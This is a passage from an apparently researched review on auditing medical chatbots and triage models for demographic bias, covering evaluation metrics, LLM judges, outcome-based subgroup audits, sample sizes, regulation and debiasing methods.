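The similarity score alone could not have shown whether an answer left out a treatment or only changed in tone. It also has no direction, so it cannot show which patient got the better answer. The main results don't include a measure of how much answers vary when the pronouns stay the same, so it is unclear how much of the variation was due to pronouns. Even a high score is limited reassurance, since adding "not" to an instruction can reverse the advice while leaving nearly all the words the same.

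Sakib, Chisty and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, tried to fix some of these problems by scoring separate components of an answer. They compared answers from GPT-4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with texts from public health bodies and the Mayo Clinic on 48 topics. Their overall score is

0.30 × matching medical terms + 0.30 × similarity of meaning + 0.25 × factual consistency + 0.15 × overlap of lists

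The models' answers averaged 51.6% for similarity of meaning but only 6.2% for matching medical terms, such as drug names and symptoms. Sakib and colleagues conclude that the models write fluently but leave out the specifics that patients need. One of GPT-4's answers correctly defined high blood pressure and scored 0.73 for similarity but 0.03 for medical terms.

Separating the components is useful because an average could hide a missing dose behind a well-written explanation. But the 6.2% probably reflects the measurement more than the models. The software did not match synonyms, so "myocardial infarction" got no credit if the reference text used "heart attack". No clinician checked the answers, and in a check on 20 samples, the software found only 61% of the important terms that people had identified. The prompt asked for concise answers with a limit of 300 tokens, while the reference texts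 averaged 287 words and ran up to 782. Even when the researchers put the reference text into the prompt, the match stayed below 10%. They blame the models' architecture, but a model given the correct text would surely do better on a fair test of whether it can name the right drug.

The claim about equity is also indirect. The models scored 13.8% lower on chronic diseases than on infectious ones, and Sakib and colleagues point out that chronic diseases affect older people and minorities more. As in the earlier example of sickle cell pain, one group could bear most of the harm. But the study compared topics and included no patients or patient groups, and the references for some diseases may be harder to match than those for others.

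### Automated judges

Automated judges could assess large numbers of answers with something closer to a reader's understanding than other software has. Their usefulness depends largely on whether they notice what a clinician would. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they notice omissions that could lead a patient to make an unsafe decision or delay care. GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3 and the medical model OpenBioLLM each graded answers with a three-point scale, a more detailed five-point scale and a checklist specific to the question.

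The researchers measured the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. This probability was 0.49 to 0.56 on 540 answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health, which clinicians had annotated for omissions, and 0.50 to 0.66 on 1,281 HealthBench conversations. Even with the judges' scores, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones. Showing the judges worked examples led them to flag more answers but did not make them better at telling incomplete answers from complete ones.

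Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they cited the same omission in only 24.6% of cases and entirely different ones in 30.2%. For an answer about weightlifting in pregnancy, the clinician noted that it did not warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge cited too little detail on warning signs and conditions such as pre-eclampsia. If a developer used the judge's verdicts to improve the model, the answer would get longer but still lack the warning about falling weights.

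These results have limits. GPT-4.1 produced the "clinician" verdicts for HealthBench by applying the physicians' criteria. GPT-5 Mini, one of the judges, also decided whether a judge's reasons matched the clinician's. Larger current models might do better. The judges scored much higher (0.85 to 0.93) when they applied the physicians' HealthBench criteria, but DeLucia and colleagues set this result aside because the reference verdicts came from the same method.

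The study tested completeness, but there is little evidence on whether automated judges agree with clinicians about equity. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies that used automated judges in healthcare. Only one assessed demographic bias, and 36 did not test their judges for any kind of bias. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the rest typically used about three.

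*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) compares judges' and people's ratings of bias, though not specifically in medicine. The judge's scores differed from a person's by about as much as two people's scores differed from each other. People also generally rated answers as more biased when the judge did. Li and colleagues report a similar result for medical quality. In one large evaluation, the correlation between a panel of judges and clinicians was 0.47, slightly higher than the 0.43 between clinicians.

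Matching human agreement is a low standard when people barely agree. A judge could agree with the physicians in the Google study as often as they agreed with each other and still miss the claim about skin thickness. Judges may also share the errors of the models they grade. Of the 49 studies, 27 used only judges from OpenAI's GPT family, and Li and colleagues warn that a GPT judge will tend to pass errors that GPT models make. If the judge and the graded model have both learned the same false claim about a group, the judge will not flag it.

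Judges also have biases about style. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), they may favour the first answer in a pair, longer answers, fluent text with weak reasoning, and answers from related models. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) adds that a judge's preference for its own answers can distort comparisons between models even when its overall agreement with people looks high. It is unclear whether judges will abstain when they lack the knowledge to decide.

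A judge's preference for longer answers could look like bias against a group. Suppose 20% of answers to both confident and less confident readers leave out something important, and a judge catches half of these omissions. It also wrongly flags 30% of complete answers to confident readers and 40% of those to less confident readers, which are shorter. The judge would then report omissions in 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 30% = 34% of answers to confident readers and 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 40% = 42% of answers to less confident readers, an eight-point gap that would come entirely from the judge's errors.

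This is the same mechanism as label choice bias, with the judge's verdict as the proxy label. *MIRA* used an automated judge to find that models left out more when the wording suggested low health literacy. That finding would be more reliable if clinicians confirmed it on a sample of answers from both groups.

### What grading finds and what a score audit finds

A language model's answer can repeat a myth about skin, blame a patient for missing appointments or accept the prejudice in a question. The 2019 algorithm could not fail in these ways because it gave hospitals only a number, and an audit of scores cannot detect such failures. Graders can find them in a single answer, without medical records and before any patient has acted on the advice. Graders who know to look for it can also notice when an answer gets the diagnosis right but leaves out the help a poor patient would need to get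 treatment.

A score audit is much better at finding small, consistent differences. The 2019 error showed up only in averages over thousands of patients. A chatbot could fail in the same way. If it told 10% of one group and 15% of an equally ill group to stay at home, each answer might look defensible to a grader, especially where the symptoms were ambiguous, and having more people read the answers one at a time would not reveal the difference.

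A score audit also does not need anyone to recognise bias, so its result does not depend on the raters' age. Bai and colleagues came closest to combining the two approaches by having nurses grade the text for quality and comparing the average grades between groups. But a nurse's grade is an opinion about what a plan should contain. The patient was invented, so no later blood tests or hospital visits could show which plans would have met the patient's needs.

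## Subgroup audits against health need

An auditor could use real patients' records to check whether a chatbot's advice matched the illness, as researchers did for the 2019 risk scores. The auditor would reduce each answer to a recommendation and compare it with the care the patient turned out to need.

### Rebuilding the 2019 audit for free text

The audit would have four steps:

1. Collect questions from real patients and record each patient's group.
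2. Put the questions to the model and code each answer's implied recommendation on an ordered scale, such as self-care, a clinic visit or emergency care.
3. Link each question to a measure of need on the same scale that does not depend on the model's answer.
4. Among patients with the same need, compare how often each group gets advice that is too weak or too strong.

Write A for the level of advice, N for the level of need and g for the group, with higher levels more urgent. At each level of need n,

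under-triage rate U(n, g) = P(A < n | N = n, group g)

over-triage rate O(n, g) = P(A > n | N = n, group g)

The 2019 audit compared how sick patients with the same score were. This version instead compares the advice given to patients with the same need, because a chatbot's advice has only a few levels. "See a doctor" covers people with very different illnesses, so the average severity of illness in each group given that advice would partly reflect how common serious disease is in the group.

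Holding need fixed matters too, as these invented figures show.

| Need | Group A patients | Under-triaged | Group B patients | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 100 | 20 (20%) | 300 | 60 (20%) |
| Clinic visit | 900 | 45 (5%) | 700 | 35 (5%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 65 (6.5%) | 1,000 | 95 (9.5%) |

The model treats the two groups alike at each level of need, but group B has a higher overall rate because more of its members have emergencies. To get a single figure, the auditor should average the gaps using the same weight w(n) for both groups:

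gap = sum over n of w(n) × [U(n, B) − U(n, A)]

The auditor also has to report over-triage, because a model that sent everyone to hospital would have an under-triage rate of zero.

If a gap appears, one method can help to explain it. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) treats a triage decision as a combination of two things: the model's estimate of the chance that the patient needs emergency care, and the cost it places on missing an emergency. If a missed emergency is k times as bad as an unnecessary referral, a model should refer a patient whose probability p of needing emergency care satisfies

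p × k > 1 − p, or p > 1 ÷ (1 + k)

If a missed emergency is k = 9 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the threshold for referral is 10%. Researchers asked a model for the probability and the recommendation in separate queries, then estimated the k that best fitted its answers. An auditor could do this for each group. A model that gives equally ill Black patients lower probabilities repeats the error reported in 2019. A different fault occurs if the model refers White patients above 10% but Black patients above 20%. Its implied k is then 9 for White patients and 4 for Black patients, so it treats a missed emergency as less than half as serious when the patient is Black. The method assumes that the model bases its advice on the probability it reports, which may not be true.

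### Problems with the questions and the coding

An audit of real questions includes only people who asked one. Linking the questions to medical records narrows the sample further, because someone who stays at home or goes to a different hospital may have no later record. If one group lacks later records more often, the audit will miss more of that group's untreated illness.

The model's advice can also change the outcome used to judge it. If a chatbot tells someone with chest pain to rest and the person does not go to hospital, the records will show no admission and the advice will look correct. The auditor can avoid this by testing the model on questions that patients sent to a clinic before any chatbot was involved. The outcomes will still reflect the clinic's replies, but not the advice of the model being tested.

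Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, developed a way to replay real hospital admissions. At each stage, the model sees only the test results and other evidence available by then, and never the doctors' assessments or plans. Reviewers who know the patient's final diagnosis then judge the model's decisions. To limit hindsight bias, the automated judge is instructed not to mark a model down for missing a diagnosis before the evidence supports it.

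That rule makes sense for testing a model, but it can hide a group difference in an audit of patients' questions. Suppose members of one group more often leave out a key symptom, such as the sudden start of the headache in Bean and colleagues' study. A reviewer who sees only their messages might consider advice to rest reasonable, even if some of these patients had an emergency. An auditor should measure need both from the message alone and from what later happened to the patient. If a gap appears only with the second measure, missing information is the likely cause, and the model may need to ask more questions.

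Choices in coding the advice can also create or hide a gap. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used four levels: monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department. An earlier study, *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*, used three levels and put most advice to see a doctor in one of them. A model could therefore tell one group to go tomorrow and another to go next month, and the results would show no difference.

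Some answers contain no recommendation to code. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on questions about breathing problems, and 1.3% to 4.0% of their answers gave no explicit recommendation. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, the range was 2.2% to 5.6%. These shares are small, but the gaps an audit looks for are also small. If such answers are more common in one group, excluding them from the audit could remove many of the patients whom the model failed to direct to care.

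Auditors will probably need an automated judge to score thousands of answers. Chen and colleagues found that automated judges and clinicians disagreed most about potential harm. The researchers had clinicians score a random sample of cases and used those scores to estimate the true rates. A subgroup audit would need a random sample scored by clinicians for each group.

### When the measure of need is biased

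The triage level a nurse assigned is the easiest measure of need to find. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) notes that existing evaluations of language models on emergency triage use levels assigned by nurses or physicians, although studies of US emergency departments have found that nurses often assign the wrong level. Zhang cites one study of more than five million visits in which about a third of the most urgent cases received the wrong level. Black men were 41% more likely to be under-triaged than White women.

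In another study of nurses' decisions, Romero Milà and Coggan compared nurses' triage levels with an algorithm's and found the largest racial disparities among patients the algorithm considered low-risk. Nurses more often gave higher priority to stable White patients than to Black and Hispanic patients with similar symptoms. The disparity was smaller or absent among patients both nurses and the algorithm considered high-risk.

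Using those levels to measure need could reverse an audit's conclusion. Suppose nurses assign too high a priority to 20 of 100 stable White patients and 10 of 100 stable Black patients. A model that gave every patient the right level would appear to under-triage 20% of the White patients and 10% of the Black patients. An auditor who trusted the nurses would report a bias against White patients, and a developer who adjusted the model to remove it would introduce a real bias in favour of White patients.

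Hospital admission is a later measure, but doctors decide whom to admit. In *Evaluating disparities by social determinants in hospital admission decisions*, Olds, Musinguzi and colleagues studied patients with COVID-19 at one hospital early in the pandemic. Illicit drug use was independently associated with being admitted to a ward instead of sent home. Having a primary language other than English was associated with admission to intensive care instead of a ward. They found no association with race, ethnicity or homelessness. This is reassuring about race at that hospital, but an audit that used admission to compare language groups could still be misleading.

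The most serious problem arises when doctors and the model miss the same patients. In an invented example, two groups each have 1,000 true emergencies, of which doctors recorded 900 in group A and 700 in group B. The model under-triages 8% of the recorded emergencies and 40% of the unrecorded ones, perhaps because unusual symptoms are difficult for both doctors and the model.

| | Group A | Group B |
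|---|---|---|
| Recorded emergencies | 900 | 700 |
| Under-triage among recorded emergencies | 8% | 8% |
| Unrecorded emergencies | 100 | 300 |
| Under-triage among unrecorded emergencies | 40% | 40% |
| True under-triage rate | 11.2% | 17.6% |

An audit based on the records would find 8% in both groups and miss a true gap of 6.4 percentage points. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

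No measure captures health need completely. Laboratory results exist only for people who get tested. Deaths are recorded fairly completely, but they are rare and reveal little about who needed a clinic visit. Independent physicians can review the whole record without being told the patient's race, but they cannot see results for tests that nobody ordered. Auditors can use several measures, as they did in 2019. They could also arrange the same tests for everyone in a smaller group of patients, which would reveal some of the illness that routine care had missed.

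### Studies that use real outcomes

The study closest to this design is *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*, by Jarrett, Yun and colleagues (2026). They used patients' outcomes to judge whether changing a detail in an emergency case led a model to change the case's priority in a harmful way. According to Young and Matthews, psychiatric history, frequent visits, homelessness, age and substance use led to harmful changes, but race, language and insurance did not.

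Outcome data are especially useful for auditing how models respond to details such as substance use or housing. Substance use can be medically important, so a change in urgency when it is mentioned may be clinically justified or prejudiced. An ordinary attribute-swap test cannot distinguish the two. Omar and colleagues found that models recommended urgent care more often for unhoused patients, but they had no outcome data to check whether those patients benefited.

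*Artificial Intolerance* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reports that stigmatising language in clinical notes shifted models towards less aggressive treatment, and that even one sentence could have an effect. The null result on race also agrees with the paper's finding on pain.

The outcome-grounded study does not fully reproduce the 2019 audit. It changes details within a case, and the 2019 algorithm would have passed such a test for race. The study also concerns emergency priorities, which are easier to compare than the advice in a long-form answer.

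Notes about substance use could also create a racial gap indirectly, as arrival by ambulance might. Suppose such a note raises a model's under-triage rate from 10% to 20% and appears in 20% of Black patients' records and 10% of White patients'. The under-triage rate would then be 12% for Black patients and 11% for White patients. Particular words could have a similar effect. *Artificial Intolerance* cites research that linked emergency physicians' use of the word "sickler" to negative attitudes towards people with sickle cell disease, who in the United States are mostly Black.

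Few other studies compare language models' outputs with real outcomes across patient groups. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews compared DeepSeek-V3.1's triage levels with hospital admissions and found a calibration gap between the sexes of only 0.013, even though the model showed bias against women in the swap test. Both results could be right even if admissions reflect men's and women's needs equally well, because real male and female patients differ in more than their names.

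Chen and colleagues used real diagnoses but did not compare patient groups. They tested seven systems on 96 heart patients at a Chinese hospital and four of them on 96 patients from MIMIC-IV, a collection of US hospital records. Among the Chinese cases in which a system reached an acceptable final diagnosis, 55.2% included an earlier decision with moderate or severe potential for harm, often because the system omitted an urgent test or treatment. Among the US cases, 76.2% did. Two groups could therefore have the same diagnostic accuracy but face different risks from earlier decisions. Chen and colleagues suggest using their method to compare matched patients, which would test for this difference.

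The ChatGPT Health study compared the product's advice with a level of need set by physicians. It used 60 versions of 30 invented scenarios, each under 16 conditions that varied details such as the patient's race, sex and access to care. The product under-triaged 52% of emergencies, but the scenarios were a stress test and do not represent the mix of questions users ask. Because the patients were invented, the study also couldn't show whether real groups with the same need describe their symptoms differently.

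### How many patients an audit needs

An audit can also fail because it is too small. Suppose the true under-triage rate is 15% in one group and 10% in another. Auditors usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting such a gap (80% power), with a 5% chance of reporting a gap when none exists. For two groups of equal size, the standard approximation is

patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

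where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Here the result is

7.85 × (0.1275 + 0.09) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 680

These rates are realistic. In the study of breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 9.3% and Grok 4.1 13.3%. In the study of late-life depression, the rates for three models ranged from 10.0% to 22.2%. But the breathing study had only 50 high-risk answers per model. If one group's rate were 10%, an audit with 50 patients in each group could reliably detect a difference only if the other group's rate were about 32% or higher.

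The calculation assumes that graders recognise every case of under-triage, which is unlikely given how many faults they missed in earlier studies. If they catch 40% of cases and raise no false alarms, the visible rates fall to 6% and 4%, and the audit needs about 1,860 patients per group. False alarms make the problem worse. If graders also flag 5% of sound answers, the visible gap is

(0.40 − 0.05) × 5 points = 1.75 points

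and the number rises to about 4,350.

Testing many groups raises the chance of a false finding. Suppose an auditor compares six groups with the largest group on five measures, such as under-triage, over-triage and missing warnings. If no real differences existed and the 30 comparisons were independent, testing each at the 5% level would give a 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79% chance of at least one false finding. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% level by 30, which replaces 1.96 in the formula with about 3.14.

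| Graders | Visible rates | Patients per group, one comparison | Patients per group, 30 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch every case | 15% and 10% | 680 | 1,380 |
| Catch 40%, no false alarms | 6% and 4% | 1,860 | 3,760 |
| Catch 40%, flag 5% of sound answers | 10.25% and 8.5% | 4,350 | 8,800 |

Combining characteristics such as race and sex creates more groups to compare, with fewer patients in each. The 12 combinations that Lee and colleagues used can form 66 pairs. An auditor can limit the number of formal tests by naming one or two main comparisons in advance and treating the rest as exploratory. They can also control the expected share of reported findings that are false, which is less strict than trying to avoid every false finding. Young and Matthews did this for their 1,386 comparisons.

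Adding patients to an audit does not correct the bias that arises when graders catch a larger share of errors in one group than in another. If the true error rates are 10% in one group and 15% in the other, and graders catch 45% of errors in the first and 30% in the second, the measured error rate is 4.5% in both. Asking the model the same question repeatedly is no substitute for adding patients, because it improves the estimate of how the model treats that patient but not of how it treats the group.

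All these figures count only patients whose need was high enough for under-triage to be possible, and whose records the auditor can link to the question. Suppose the group with the 15% rate makes up a tenth of a chatbot's users, a tenth of questions come from people who need urgent care, and the auditor can link a fifth of those to a medical record. The larger group supplies plenty of patients, which reduces the number needed from the smaller group to about 430. Finding them would still take

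430 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 215,000 conversations

even with perfect graders. Smaller gaps are much harder to find. The one-point gap in the example about substance use would take about 16,000 patients per group.

### Who holds the data

A large chatbot company can easily collect 215,000 health conversations, but its logs rarely contain users' race or what happened to their health afterwards. It could ask users to report both, though those who agreed might differ from those who did not. Some ChatGPT users now connect their medical records, which could supply outcomes if they consented to that use. But an audit based on these records would leave out people who have none, many of whom have the most trouble getting care.

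A company could instead guess race from names or addresses, but wrong guesses would make the groups look more alike. If two groups of equal size have rates of 15% and 10%, and the company assigns 20% of each to the wrong group, the measured rates become 14% and 11%. Even if graders made no mistakes, the audit would then need about 1,900 patients per group instead of 680 to detect the difference.

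Hospitals are in a better position to audit the tools they use. They usually record race, diagnoses and later visits, and some can run language models on this information without releasing it. The University of California, San Francisco's *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?* (2024) describes a study in which the university's researchers used GPT-4 to judge urgency from the notes of 251,000 adult emergency visits. They removed the patients' identities and accessed the model through the university's secure platform. The study compared the model's judgments with nurses' triage levels, but a hospital with similar records could also check them against later outcomes and compare the results across patient groups.

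Messages that patients send their doctors through an online portal may be the best material available for a first audit, because they are in patients' own words and the hospital can link them to each patient's race and later diagnoses. The results would apply less well to people who ask a chatbot because they have no doctor.

Outside researchers usually have neither the conversations nor the linked records. Collections such as MIMIC-IV help, but they contain clinicians' notes and test results, not questions to a chatbot, and their terms restrict how researchers can use them. To comply with MIMIC-IV's terms, Chen and colleagues processed its records only with models they hosted themselves. This ruled out GPT-5.6 Sol for that part of the study, although they tested it on the Chinese hospital's records.

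### What the law requires

The US federal rule closest to a duty to audit is 45 CFR 92.210. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued it in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal financial assistance. The rule applies when the organisations running these programmes, called covered entities, use tools to support decisions about patients' care. These tools include paper triage flowcharts as well as software, according to *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

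The rule also creates two continuing duties (text reproduced in CustomsMobile, 2024). A covered entity must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from the tool's use. Neither duty requires a subgroup audit or the publication of results by group.

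Because the rule focuses on inputs, it would probably have required a hospital to identify the 2019 algorithm, which used age and sex but not race. A similar algorithm that used only past costs could have produced the same racial bias without being covered by that requirement. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but a hospital might have no reason to look for a problem.

Language models are also difficult to classify under the rule. A tool that reads a clinical note usually receives the patient's age and sex, though in a sentence rather than a separate field. Treating them as inputs that "measure" age and sex seems reasonable, but the rule's wording does not settle this. The rule is harder to apply when the only clue to a writer's background is a name or dialect in the message.

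Consumer chatbots probably fall outside the rule in most cases. Its duties apply to covered entities, and a company that sells a chatbot directly to the public does not become one simply because users ask about their health. But the rule could cover a hospital's use of the same model in its patient portal to advise people on where to seek care.

Covered entities had to comply with the two duties by 1 May 2025. Around that time, the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* reported that HHS's enforcement plans had become less clear, partly because the department had removed some of its online guidance. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. In June 2026, the department's notice in the Federal Register (2026) listed the affected provisions, which do not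 include Section 92.210, and confirmed that the rest of the rule remained in force.

A more recent change could weaken the rule in practice. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule that removes disparate impact from the department's regulations under Title VI, the civil rights law that bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. A policy has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than another, even if it does not mention the group and nobody intended the harm. The 2019 algorithm fits this definition well. Because Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, the change may make it harder to act against a similar algorithm, but its effect on section 92.210 is unclear.

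HHS has also eased its certification requirements for electronic health record software. Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that the final rule, issued in October, made fewer changes than the department first proposed. Certification applies to the record systems that hospitals buy, so it would not by itself give outside researchers the data to audit a consumer chatbot.

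States can take a stricter view than the federal government, as New York's regulators did over unintentional bias in the 2019 algorithm. That gives a company a reason to check its results by group, but does not legally require it to do so and publish what it finds.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to such a requirement. Developers of high-risk systems, including those that triage emergency patients, must document how accurate each system is for the specific groups they intend it to be used on. The Act also allows them, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when they need it to detect and correct bias. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for triage systems until as late as December 2027. Even then, a general chatbot may not count as high-risk if its developer does not intend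 it for triage.

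## Correcting the bias once it is found

Working with the manufacturer, Obermeyer and colleagues cut the bias reported in 2019 by 84% by changing only the label. The algorithm had a single target, so no later round of training could undo the change. The researchers knew the size and direction of the gap and could check whether a new version narrowed it. The insurance data also included diagnoses, a better measure of need.

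Language models meet these conditions poorly. Developers train each model on several targets and rarely disclose them. The direction of the error also varies between models, so an adjustment that made women's triage levels more urgent would help with DeepSeek-V3.1 but widen the gap in GPT-4o-mini, which already favoured women. And most test cases describe invented patients, so there is no record of what they needed.

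Most remedies therefore aim instead to make a model give the same answer when only the patient's identity changes. This is easier to check than whether the advice meets the patient's needs. But a model could pass this check and still fail one group, as in the sickle cell example.

### Changing the prompt

The easiest remedy is to tell the model in the prompt to be fair, which anyone can do without retraining it. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* found that seven of its 24 studies had tried a remedy, four with prompts and three with debiasing algorithms. Six of the seven reported less bias. According to the review, studies with negative results are less likely to be published. Its searches ended in July 2024.

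Young and Matthews tested two changes to the prompt on their five triage models. In the first, they told the model to judge only clinical severity and ignore demographics. In the second, they removed the patient's name, age and sex and replaced "he" and "she" with "they". The table shows the flip rates.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Fairness instruction | Identity removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 11.7% | 0.5% |
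| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 38.1% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.3% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 34.3% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 48.9% | 63.5% |

The fairness instruction helped only Gemini-3-Flash. Its flip rate stayed the same, but the ratio of less urgent levels given to women to those given to men fell from 1.34 to 1.10, with no loss of accuracy. The ratio for DeepSeek-V3.1, the most biased model, hardly changed, going from 2.15 to 2.12. Mistral-Small-3.2 became much more erratic without favouring either sex, and GPT-4.1-Nano began to disadvantage men.

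Removing identity details eliminated DeepSeek-V3.1's bias against women, bringing the ratio to 1.00, but its flip rate barely changed. Without those details, the two prompts in each pair were nearly identical, so most of the remaining flips are probably due to instability. The same may be true of Nemotron-3-Super, whose flip rate rose.

All five models agreed less with the hospital's triage levels once the details were removed, with a small drop for Gemini-3-Flash and a large one for Nemotron-3-Super. Part of the drop may come from removing age, which matters in triage because chest pain is more worrying at 70 than at 20. Removing details is also harder in a consumer chatbot, where dialect and spelling can hint at who is writing. It would not have helped in the 2019 case, because the algorithm never received race as an input.

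Fairness instructions are just as unpredictable outside medicine. *RupeeBias* (2026) tested financial guidance for people in India and found that adding the sentence "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased" reduced bias in many models but increased it in GLM 5.1. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro, 2026) found that telling models to be fair improved the fairness of their recommendations by up to 74%, but sometimes led them to over-promote particular groups.

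Asking a model to reason step by step has also had mixed results. It lowered agreement with the hospital's triage levels in all five models that Young and Matthews tested, and raised the flip rate in four. The flip rate stayed steady in the fifth, Gemini-3-Flash, but this is not evidence of fairness because the model put 93% of patients in the most urgent level. But *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* suggests that step-by-step reasoning may reduce differences by race and sex without affecting accuracy.

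Examples may work better than instructions. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* (2025) added representative past cases to the prompt when asking models to predict deaths in intensive care. The cases improved both accuracy and fairness, and guided the models more effectively than simple fairness instructions did.

### Training on paired cases

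Developers who can retrain a model have stronger tools. Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, used preference tuning but created the pairs of better and worse answers automatically:

1. A "teacher" model, Google's Gemini, answers a medical question that does not mention the patient's identity.
2. The teacher adds a randomly chosen race, ethnicity or gender to the question, and the model under repair answers this version twice.
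3. Software measures which of the two answers is closer in meaning to the teacher's.
4. Training makes the closer answer more probable relative to the other one.

For each pair, the training procedure tries to minimise

loss = −log σ(β × (c − d) − γ)

where c and d are the average log-probabilities per token that the model gives to the closer and the more distant answer, and σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z). The constant β sets how strongly the difference counts, and γ is the margin by which the closer answer should win.

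Poulain and colleagues used about 1,500 questions from EquityMedQA, the collection by Pfohl and colleagues, to tune four models with seven to nine billion parameters, and tested them on pain relief, referrals, imaging and triage. Before tuning, the probability that Llama 3-OpenBioLLM would recommend imaging differed between groups by more than 15 percentage points in six of ten cases, and by 35 points in the worst. After tuning, the largest gaps shrank in all four models. Accuracy on 500 questions about medical research did not decline much.

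The gains held across several small models and on tasks outside the training data. But the tests used yes-or-no answers and five-point ratings, so they do not show whether long-form answers became fairer.

The teacher's answer is also a proxy label. If the teacher leaves a warning out of everyone's answers, the model it trains will learn to leave it out too. Poulain and colleagues reduced bias nearly as much when each model acted as its own teacher. This suggests that the method mainly makes answers more consistent, which doesn't necessarily make them better.

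*Mitigating the Risk of Health Inequity Exacerbated by Large Language Models* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduces EquityGuard, which uses contrastive training to make a model's embeddings of the same question more similar with and without an irrelevant social detail, such as the patient's race.

EquityGuard cut LLaMA3 8B's average error rate from 21.2% to 19.8% on medical exam questions with identity details added. Most of this gain had little to do with identity, because the error rate on the original questions fell by almost as much, from 20.6% to 19.3%. For questions about Black patients, the error rate was 1.4 percentage points higher than on the original questions before EquityGuard and 1.0 points higher after.

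The results were less consistent when the models matched patients to clinical trials. The table gives a ranking score, where higher is better.

| Model and patient group | Before EquityGuard | With EquityGuard |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3, Native American | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| LLaMA3, Asian | 72.6% | 70.5% |
| LLaMA3, low income | 81.3% | 89.8% |
| LLaMA3, disabled | 79.1% | 59.9% |
| Mistral, low income | 73.4% | 56.7% |

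Racial groups became more equal partly because the best-served group got worse matches. Match quality fell much more for disabled patients in LLaMA3 and low-income patients in Mistral, which could keep people out of trials that might help them. Ji and colleagues emphasise the improvements, but a hospital adopting the method would have to check each group separately.

### Changing the reward

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), Demir, Shen and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the 2019 change of label. They first trained a small language model on 10,000 conversations that did not refer to people, which left it nearly free of demographic bias but not very helpful. They then trained several copies of it, each with a different form of reward. The questions came in pairs that differed only in whether they described someone as Black or white, or as female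 or male. About half were health questions from HealthBench.

The first copy learned from an ordinary reward model. Its answers became more helpful, but the differences between groups grew. To find out why, Demir and colleagues had the reward model score identical answers to both versions of a question. An answer scored about 0.24 points higher on average when the question described a white person. This constant preference should do no harm, as in the earlier example of model X.

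But the preference was not the same for every answer. Answers that the language model had written for a white person scored 0.33 points higher under the white version of the question, while those it had written for a Black person scored only 0.15 points higher. The reward model therefore gave a small bonus for tailoring an answer to the stated race:

(0.33 − 0.15) ÷ 2 = 0.09 points

The bonus for sex was 0.15 points. Unlike a constant preference, this bonus can change which answers score best, so training makes the model answer the two groups differently.

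The most successful alternative compares the two sets of answers under a single version of the question. Software rewrites the answers for men as if they were for women, for example by changing "he" to "she", and the reward model scores both sets as answers to the woman's question. The process is then repeated with the man's question, with the answers for women rewritten as if they were for men. Training penalises any difference between the two sets' average scores. This kept the copy's answers to the two groups more alike, with little loss of helpfulness. Like the other alternatives, it slowed the growth of bias but did not stop it.

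This is good evidence that the choice of reward can affect how a language model treats different groups, at least in one small model. It does not fully reproduce the 2019 repair, because the new reward made answers more equal without measuring need any better. Automated judges also assessed the long-form answers one at a time, so they had to infer how the model would have answered someone from the other group.

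A reward that measured need better would probably have to come from clinicians, who could rewrite biased or incomplete answers for the model to learn from. Rewriting lets an expert add a warning that is missing from both answers in a comparison. But the physicians and equity experts who overlooked the false claim about skin thickness might also have left it in a rewrite. None of the studies above tested this method.

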